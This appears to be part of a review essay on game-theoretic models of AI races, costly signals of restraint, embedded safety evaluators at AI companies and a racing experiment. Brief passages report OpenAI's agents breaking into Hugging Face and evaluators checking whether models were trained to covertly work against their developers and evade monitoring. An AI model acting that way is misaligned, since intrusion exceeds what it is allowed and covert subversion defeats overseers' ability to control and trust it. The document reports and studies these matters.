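In the basic model only the winner's safety matters, but a developer that comes second still has a powerful AI system and can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that both sides' safety counts, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters. Each side bears the full loss from its own caution, a lower chance of winning, but gets only part of the benefit. When neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two sides'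 safety levels count equally, each side chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's counted. The exception is a side that was already well into the range where complete safety is its best choice.

### When rivals can see each other stop

In these models, rivals learn about each other once and then choose once, whereas real developers can watch each other for years and respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask how far two such firms would go in a race.

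In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier (the technology of the more advanced firm) risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose that development raises a firm's profits by 0.5 a year, that its rival's development lowers them by 0.25 a year, and that the annual disaster rate climbs as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped will stop too once the disaster rate reaches 0.5, the rate at which its own development raises its profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond that point, because each knows that if it stopped there, its rival would see this and stop as well, so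 continuing would only add risk.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that an upper bound of this kind holds in every equilibrium. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the example the two bounds are equal, so both firms stop at a disaster rate of exactly 0.5. With other profit functions, the firms may stop earlier, and one may stop before the other.

Perfect information limits the race in this model but doesn't make it safe. A disaster rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of disaster within a year. The firms would prefer to stop earlier if they could be sure of stopping together. Joint development raises each firm's profits by only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so they would agree to stop when the disaster rate reached 0.25. Neither calculation includes the harm to everyone else.

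### Slow news and distrust

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Transparency generally means how quickly and accurately each side sees what the other has built or whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh measure it by ω, the rate at which a firm detects its rival's stop, so the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival continues to create risk. If the delay is long enough, it may be better to keep racing.

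In their numerical example, the disaster rate is already 1 a year, so each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1 a year. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped (ω below 1/15). Even then, both firms stop in other equilibria. When detection is fast enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still go too far, because each would like the other to stop first, but under fairly general conditions the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

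Up to this point, each firm in the model is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a "crazy" rival that will never stop, much like the committed racers in the cheap-talk models. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, and find three zones.

- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- If trust is intermediate, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
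- If trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds.

An agreement to stop can collapse because detection is faster. Suppose the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The table shows a firm's expected earnings from four courses of action, as multiples of its current annual profit.

| Detection rate (average delay) | Stop at the agreed time | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and wait for the rival to follow | Race forever against a rival that does the same |
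|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (40 months) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 (12 months) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 (6 months) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The agreed stop assumes that a rational rival will stop at the same time. With an average delay of 40 months, waiting for confirmation is too dangerous, so a firm that expects a rational rival to stop will stop too. With a delay of 12 months, a firm does better to keep racing until it sees whether its rival has stopped, but a rational rival will reason the same way, so neither stops. With a delay of six months, a rival would learn of a stop soon enough for a firm to stop first, on the chance that the rival is rational and will follow. In this example, the agreed stop fails once the detection rate passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 1.79.

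The possibility of stopping that returns at a detection rate of 1.79 is weaker than the one that disappeared at 0.43, because the firms can no longer stop together and one has to risk stopping first. At a detection rate of 2, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%. Even instant detection lowers this limit only to about 30%. The true probability could be much lower than these limits.

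The example also assumes an unusually desperate situation, in which disaster arrives within about a year on average if the firms keep racing. That is why a firm might stop for an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The discount rate of 0.1 also violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition for this case, which is that the rate should exceed the 0.25 by which joint development raises profits. The pattern still holds when the condition is met. With a discount rate of 0.3 and odds of 0.25, the agreed stop fails at a detection rate of about 0.56 and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 2.07, by the same formulas.

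The result implies that a plan to make developers report pauses promptly could remove the only equilibrium in which distrustful rivals stop, if it cut the average delay from 40 months to 12. Cutting the delay to a few weeks would avoid this problem, provided that trust was above the minimum that even instant detection requires.

### Pacing instead of stopping

Developers can also slow down without stopping, and speed up again if a rival takes advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose how fast to develop its technology, up to a maximum speed, and change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Once either firm's technology goes beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

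The model compares two ways of playing, racing and pacing. Under the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at speed *g*. If they are slightly beyond safety research, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind its rival races to draw level, and the leader waits for it if the leader benefits from waiting. But if the technology is too far beyond safety research, both firms race because they would lose too much by waiting, so firms can pace only if they start before the gap gets that large.

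Which profile can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the edge of safety exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. There are two cutoffs, which depend on α, the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's development lowers them.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
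|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down to the speed of safety research. If the danger is smaller than that, neither firm wants a slower race. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, a leader will slow down even though its rival doesn't.

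In one example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing together from the edge of safety is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival always to race will race too. A leader with a small head start gets 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing immediately.

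The difference is small but enough to keep both firms in the worse equilibrium. This middle region resembles a stag hunt, and a claim that changes expectations about a rival's plans could move both firms to either equilibrium. Neither paper models such claims, since each firm sees what the other has done.

A capability claim can also change how dangerous rivals think development is. If a developer reports that its newest model can do serious harm, and this raises the effective hazard that firms perceive from 0.9 to 1.1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. If reassuring safety results lower the perceived hazard to 0.4, permanent pacing becomes impossible, even if the results are correct, because the remaining danger no longer justifies the loss of profit to firms, though the public might disagree. Faster safety research, by contrast, makes firms willing to pace to avoid smaller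 risks. If the disaster rate is the same however far the technology is beyond safety research, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs.

### The gap between internal and released models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm deploys its internal models after a fixed lag *L*, and they become visible, profitable and dangerous only at that point. A firm that secretly starts racing will be (1 − *g*)*L* ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race as well, but it never catches up because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

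In the same example, with a constant disaster rate of 0.9 beyond the edge of safety, the paper's formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. At that lag, the cheating firm's head start makes its profits about 36% higher than in a race from a level start, for as long as both firms survive. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the longest lag at which pacing can last falls to 0.09. Below 0.5, pacing can't last however short the lag is, and at 1 or above, it can last at any lag. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these numbers can't be converted into months of secrecy, but they show that the lag matters most when the danger is moderate.

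Accurate and prompt claims about internal models make restraint easier here, the opposite of what happens when level rivals learn they are level under Armstrong's rule. The difference lies in what a rival can do with the information. In Armstrong's model, it learns how much safety it must give up to win a single contest. In this one, it learns that the other firm has broken the arrangement, and its ability to respond is what discourages the breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag. (Whether companies' promises to admit them are credible is a question about commitment.)

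Their two papers also seem to disagree, since faster detection can destroy restraint in *Racing to Ruin*, while a shorter lag never makes restraint harder in the later one. In the earlier paper, a firm that is unsure whether its rival will ever stop has to make an irreversible choice, and faster news does harm because it reduces what the firm loses by delaying that choice. In the later paper, firms can change speed at any time and each knows the other is rational, so neither has a reason to wait for proof. Real developers can resume work after a pause, as in the later paper, but they do not fully trust each other, as in the earlier one. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms could resume, the upper bound on the race would no longer hold. Threats to resume could either sustain a longer race or support an earlier stop, and they are still working out when each happens.

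### How a claim about the gap changes the game

Most of the models so far involve firms or states that are identical or differ only in capability. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a race in which one state is ahead, and ask when each state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which presents the model, is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

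Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, a figure that is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. A state has a higher chance of winning if it races while the other pauses. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be far greater than 1. *C* and the capability gap determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.

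- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.

The formulas in the preprint's appendix give the boundaries. The table uses the preprint's values for a winner-takes-all race in which the states are fairly certain what it takes to succeed. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

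| Cost of catastrophe *C* | No gap (50%) | Gap of 0.1 (73%) | Gap of 0.2 (88%) | Gap of 0.3 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Trust | Subversion | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Suppose two states believe they are level, and one then announces a breakthrough that convinces both that it leads by 0.2. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 5, the announcement helps, because the leader is now safe enough to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, seeing this, pauses too. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 3, the announcement can end a mutual pause. The leader still pauses, but the laggard now has only a 12% chance of winning if it pauses too. Racing raises that chance to 38% and creates a catastrophe risk of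 about 6%, compared with none under a mutual pause.

At a cost of 1, the announcement has no effect, since both states race anyway. At the same cost, an announcement that convinced them of a gap of 0.3 would make the leader feel secure enough to pause. The risk would then fall from 15% to about 3%, because catastrophe could follow only if the laggard won.

A claim that closes the perceived gap moves the states leftward in the table. When China's developers appear to catch up with America's, for example, the leader in the model becomes less secure and the laggard less desperate. At a cost of 5, this replaces a guaranteed pause with one that requires trust. At a cost of 3, it replaces a race by the laggard with a situation in which both might agree to pause. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether they agree.

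The claim may also change how certain the states are about the path to superintelligence. The preprint's measure of uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness in the contest function of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the table's value of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 moves two evenly matched states facing a catastrophe cost of 3 from Trust to Safe Harmony. An announcement that made the path much clearer would move them back. A breakthrough can both widen the gap between the states and raise decisiveness, and these changes may have opposite effects.

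The model assumes that both states know the size of the gap, so it can show the effect of a claim only if the claim persuades both sides equally. A leader that exaggerated, however, would know that its real lead was smaller. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture, based on Armstrong's finding about information, that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium more stable. The later work on decisiveness suggests that this need not be true when luck plays a large part.

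### More rivals and less reliable information

These results are all easiest to obtain with two rivals, but there are more than two leading AI developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, the upper bound still holds with more firms if they see each other perfectly. The last firm still racing would stop at the bound, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. Distrust is harder to overcome in a larger group. A single firm can keep advancing the frontier, so a stop works only if every firm follows. If a firm thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 90% chance of following, it should expect only a 66% chance that all four will. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect a moratorium to be stable under a narrower range of conditions when more states are involved.

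A single company's claim also reveals less than the models assume. In Emery-Xu's public case, each side knows its own capabilities and its rival's. When one developer publishes a test result, its rivals learn something about its capabilities, but it learns nothing about theirs. Only the rivals can then work out whether the race is close. None of the three information cases covers this situation, so comparing private with public information does not show whether one more announcement makes a race safer.

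That model also fixes each side's capability, so learning about a rival can change only how much a side spends on safety. Real developers can become more capable by raising money, hiring researchers and buying computing power. A developer that learns it is far behind might give up, as the model suggests, or it might persuade its investors or its government to pay for a much larger effort. The calming effect of a large gap is probably weaker where such help is available.

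The models also assume that everyone draws the correct conclusions from the information they have, and that a state or a company has a single set of goals. Roussel and colleagues give the example of a US governing party that wants to win the next election and so may choose policies that are worse for the country in the long run. Such a government might treat a rival's modest advance as an emergency, even if its experts had expected that advance.

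Rivals may also disagree about whether stopping would help. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing models remain dangerous, growth in the risk discourages further development. A high but constant risk can't stop the race, and raising the risk by the same amount at every stage of development prolongs it, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. A warning that current models are already very dangerous could therefore prolong the race, unless it also persuaded firms that the next models would be more dangerous.

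Finally, firms in these models may learn late that a rival has stopped, but they never receive a false report. In practice, an announced pause may be untrue or may cover only some of a company's work. How reliable a report must be before a firm should act on it depends on how dangerous the race is. In the trust example, suppose a firm hears that its rival has stopped and must choose between stopping for good and racing forever. With a disaster rate of 1 a year, the formulas imply that it should stop if the report has at least a 5% chance of being true, because racing is so likely to end in disaster. At a disaster rate of 0.6 a year, the threshold is 19%. If the firm can instead wait for better evidence, it may require a much higher chance before stopping.

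## Models of costly signals: when a claim or a promise of restraint can be believed

A rival's halt in training is credible evidence of caution only if a cautious developer gains by halting and a reckless one would lose by it. Suppose a six-month halt wins other developers' trust, which is worth 5. If a cautious developer loses 3 by halting, because it wanted much of that time for safety work anyway, and a reckless one loses 8, only the cautious developer will halt, so its rivals can take the halt as evidence of caution. But if trust is worth 10 to the reckless developer, because it could overtake rivals who had relaxed, it will halt too, and rivals will learn nothing from the halt even though the reckless developer still gives up 8 to make it.

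Imbrie, Daniels and Toner use a looser definition in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They call a signal costly if backing down or failing to deliver would harm its sender politically, financially or in reputation. They describe four mechanisms (tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs), which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

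### A state that could dominate its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to a harder case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the ability to get its way against every other country indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that this may never be technically possible. But an adversary might fear the advantage enough to start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

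In their game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and state B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not, A gains the decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Patell and Guest leave the payoffs as letters. For illustration, suppose that each side loses 10 in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 40, and A gains 50 if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. If A holds back, both get 0. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 1/4, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 10.

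| Mechanism | When A pays | The most a restrained A would pay to avoid war | The least that stops an aggressive A from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | No limit, since it never has to pay | 50 |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | 10 | No amount is enough |
| Installment costs | Later, whether or not it exploits | 10 | No amount is enough |
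| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund if it holds back | No limit, since it gets the money back | 50 |

Tying hands means accepting a penalty for breaking a promise. A government might vow in public never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, or a developer might commit itself to testing its models. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would lose 10 by exploiting its advantage, so it holds back and B has no reason to attack. B never finds out which kind of state it faces, because both kinds make and keep the promise. But the penalty is usually only a loss of reputation, which may not be enough to deter A. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other states could do little to a country that dominated them. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A makes the promise, waits,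 and breaks it for a net gain of 20.

A promise can reveal A's type only if an aggressive A would rather fight than make it. Patell and Guest show that this is possible if an aggressive A fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war, perhaps because B might catch up. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 60. The aggressive A then makes no promise, so B correctly infers that A is aggressive and attacks.

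A pays sunk costs immediately and cannot recover them. CSET's example is large investments in facilities for testing AI. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid a war that would leave it 10 worse off. An aggressive A would spend up to 60, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to gain 50. An aggressive A would therefore send any signal that a restrained A would. This result assumes that the signal is equally expensive for both kinds of state. The six-month halt was credible because the reckless developer lost more from it.

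Installment costs come later, but A owes them however it behaves. Examples in AI are long-running schemes to verify what systems do or to account for the use of chips in data centres. Installment costs fail in the game for the same reason as sunk costs, with the same limits of 10 and 60. In practice, a state could stop paying, and its rivals might take that as a warning, but the game does not include this possibility.

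With reducible costs, A pays at the start and recovers the money if it behaves well. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This does not depend on voters' anger. However, the chips would have to be worth at least as much as what the United States could gain by breaking its promise, and a country that AI had made far richer might be willing to lose them. It might also be strong enough to take them back. Patell and Guest concede that such schemes lie far outside what governments now consider.

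All four mechanisms assume that A's aims stay the same, but elections and other events can change them. Patell and Guest calculate that B will wait only if the chance of a restrained A turning aggressive before it gains the advantage is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited, or 1/4 in the example. Their formula assumes that a state that turned aggressive would exploit its advantage. But a penalty of 60 would still deter a state that valued exploitation at 50, so new leaders would break the promise only if they valued exploitation at more than 60 or found a way to escape the penalty.

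A state could also try to make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. This would reassure its adversaries only if they believed that every system they knew of would refuse and that no others existed. To rule out hidden systems, they might have to track much of the country's computing power.

### Proving capability and proving restraint

Capability is easier to prove than restraint, because a demonstration can be conclusive. For example, a developer without a capable model cannot produce a working attack on well-defended software. Restraint concerns what a developer or state will choose to do later, possibly with systems that nobody has built yet.

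Proof of capability can also make a promise of restraint harder to believe. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is aggressive and a 50% chance that A will gain a decisive advantage. B's average loss from waiting is 0.4 × 0.5 × 40, or 8, which is less than the cost of war, so B waits. If a demonstration raises B's estimate of the chance of an advantage to 90%, the average loss rises to 14.4 and B attacks, although it has learned nothing about A's intentions. To prevent the attack, A would have to persuade B that the chance that A is aggressive is below 28%.

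A company can make its government's assurances harder for a rival to believe. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao which found that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power. An adversary that thinks this way may discount the US government's assurances whenever an American developer announces a breakthrough.

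Some signals of restraint also suggest capability. Patell and Guest propose closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, and a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They warn that adversaries could take either step as a hint that new weapons were close, and speed up their own work in response. They still expect the oversight to do more good than harm, because it would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos similarly signalled both restraint and capability. It counted as restraint only because the company also said the model was dangerous enough to withhold.

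### Reading developers' conduct

A company usually has less to gain from deceiving its rivals than a state that could dominate the world does, so smaller costs may make its signals credible. Rosenstock proposes reading developers' acts, such as agreeing to an independent audit, as signals of beneficence, meaning evidence that their technology and methods are good for society. Regulators struggle to write rules that keep up with the technology, so they would benefit from knowing which visible acts reliably go with good conduct. Such signals could also help well-meaning developers that cannot afford to be more careful on their own. In models from economics and evolutionary biology, signals of cooperative intent can make risky cooperation stable.

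Developers can fake many of these signals, as Rosenstock acknowledges. A statement of ethical principles requires no change in behaviour. Once a good score on a fairness test brings rewards, developers have a reason to improve the score without improving anything else. Costlier signals are harder to fake, but the developer that sends them may lose to competitors that don't. In Rosenstock's basic model, the sender and receiver both gain when the receiver learns the truth, and they can settle on a shared meaning by trial and error. The model offers little help with these problems because rival developers often lack that common interest.

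Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described Anthropic's delayed release of Claude as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic had trained the first version by 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. They also observed that hardly anyone noticed the signal, because Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document. Even an attentive rival could have learned little from the delay, because a company whose product was not ready, or that lacked the computing power to serve customers, would also have released late. The choices of a small company in 2022 are also weak evidence of what it will do with far more revenue at stake.

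Anthropic later tried to tie its own hands with an explicit promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

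The change shows that a promise only loosely binds a company that can rewrite it. Still, Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly instead of breaking it, which suggests that it expected a breach to do it more harm than a withdrawal. The new position is easier to believe, because a developer that is well ahead loses less by pausing. But it gives rivals less reason to hold back. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when two developers are level, which is the most dangerous case in many of the race models, and it can end any pause if a rival catches up.

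### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspection can make lying less rewarding without making honesty much less so. Suppose a developer gains 5 from being trusted and loses 1 in secrecy by admitting evaluators. If they catch it hiding a problem, it loses another 10 and gains no trust. An honest developer gains 4 overall. A dishonest one gains on average only if the evaluators' chance of catching it is below about 27%. It might still invite them in if it could restrict what they saw enough to keep the chance below that level.

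In September 2026, alongside its chief executive's call for pacing, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

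NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* give the terms of METR's work at Anthropic. For Apollo's work at OpenAI, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits there on talking to staff.

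| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance, and Apollo must involve it before any substantive talks with others |
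| Publishing | METR needs no approval and can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; it must attest to anything that rests only on talks with staff |

Evaluators with this access can check claims that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded OpenAI's models for covertly working against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). These assessments concern the models' safety and do not establish whether OpenAI intends to race or would keep a promise to stop.

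Rivals, regulators and the public will learn only what the evaluators publish, and they may learn it late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators make them public. A rival could instead test the models itself. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, but only the public ones. The tests did not cover unreleased models, which give a rival most reason to worry.

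The main drawback for the companies is losing secrecy. NDTV reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need the details that a company most wants to protect. Evaluators can also become targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed that they had reached nothing sensitive.

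An evaluator can reduce this problem by reading the secret material and telling the public whether it matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers then have to trust the evaluator. METR has some record of independence. In May it publicly concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, which is better evidence of openness than inviting a reviewer that had only praised it.

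Anthropic's other choices are less convincing. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

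By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge in the case of METR, while OpenAI had kept only part of Altman's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's assignment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He thinks it may satisfy the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, which called for independent assessments. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors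 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Even with full access, evaluators might miss a hidden problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Restrictions on access make detection even less likely. They also leave rivals unsure what to infer, because a developer protecting ordinary trade secrets and a developer hiding a dangerous model would both ask for them.

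## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

The models in the previous sections assume that players draw the right conclusions from what they know about their rivals. Researchers can test this assumption by putting people in similar situations and watching what they choose. In laboratory experiments, participants play a short game for small amounts of money, and the experimenter decides who plays which version. In simulation games, participants act as governments and AI companies for several hours and can try almost anything.

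### Racing against a rival in plain view

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 2.4 units per round against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

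Players who chose Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The last column of the table shows how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe after the first round. The other columns show average earnings for players who never vary their choice.

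| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Participants' Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

If these were the only two strategies, the 60% and 90% versions would be stag hunts. In the 60% version, a player should choose Unsafe once the chance of facing an Unsafe rival exceeds 32%. In the 90% version the threshold is 97%, so Unsafe play should have been much rarer, but participants chose it just as often as in the 60% version. They chose it more often in the 10% version, which Fernández Domingos and Han added after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

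Choosing Unsafe was sometimes reasonable. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, and it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, even in the 90% version. Participants chose Unsafe far more often than that. A winner who chose it at the average rate in the 90% version had a 51% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest is that people tended to follow their rivals. In a regression that includes both players' previous moves and the distance between the players, a rival's Unsafe move in the last round multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.863, p < 0.001). A person who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 70% of the time. In the fullest model, where the effects of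 moves and positions can depend on each other, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a participant whose own last move was Safe.

The regression that the two researchers planned in advance gives weaker support, with a coefficient of 0.282 and a p-value of 0.057. It accounts for how often each pair played Unsafe overall, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that took more risks throughout.

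The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so people who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. But this figure applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it becomes −0.238 (p = 0.113) when the model omits the participant's first-round choice. Adding up the fullest model's coefficients for the other cases gives mixed results.

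| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

After choosing Unsafe, people who were behind were somewhat less likely to choose it again. Participants chose Safe only 42% of the time, so fewer than half of the rounds can have followed two Safe moves. In a simpler model that gives race position a single effect, leaders were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (0.106, p < 0.1).

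Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. When imitation is highly sensitive to earnings, Unsafe play almost disappears in the 90% version. The model fit participants' choices only when imitation was made 200 times less sensitive to earnings and more random switching was allowed. Participants seem to have responded to the payoffs much less than the race models assume.

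The experiment tests how people react to a rival's actual progress, not to claims about it. Each participant saw accurate information about the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. People who copy a rival's corner-cutting when they see it might also copy it when they only hear about it, or they might discount what they hear. To find out, an experimenter could hide the positions, let players report their own, and compare the results with a version in which the reports must be true.

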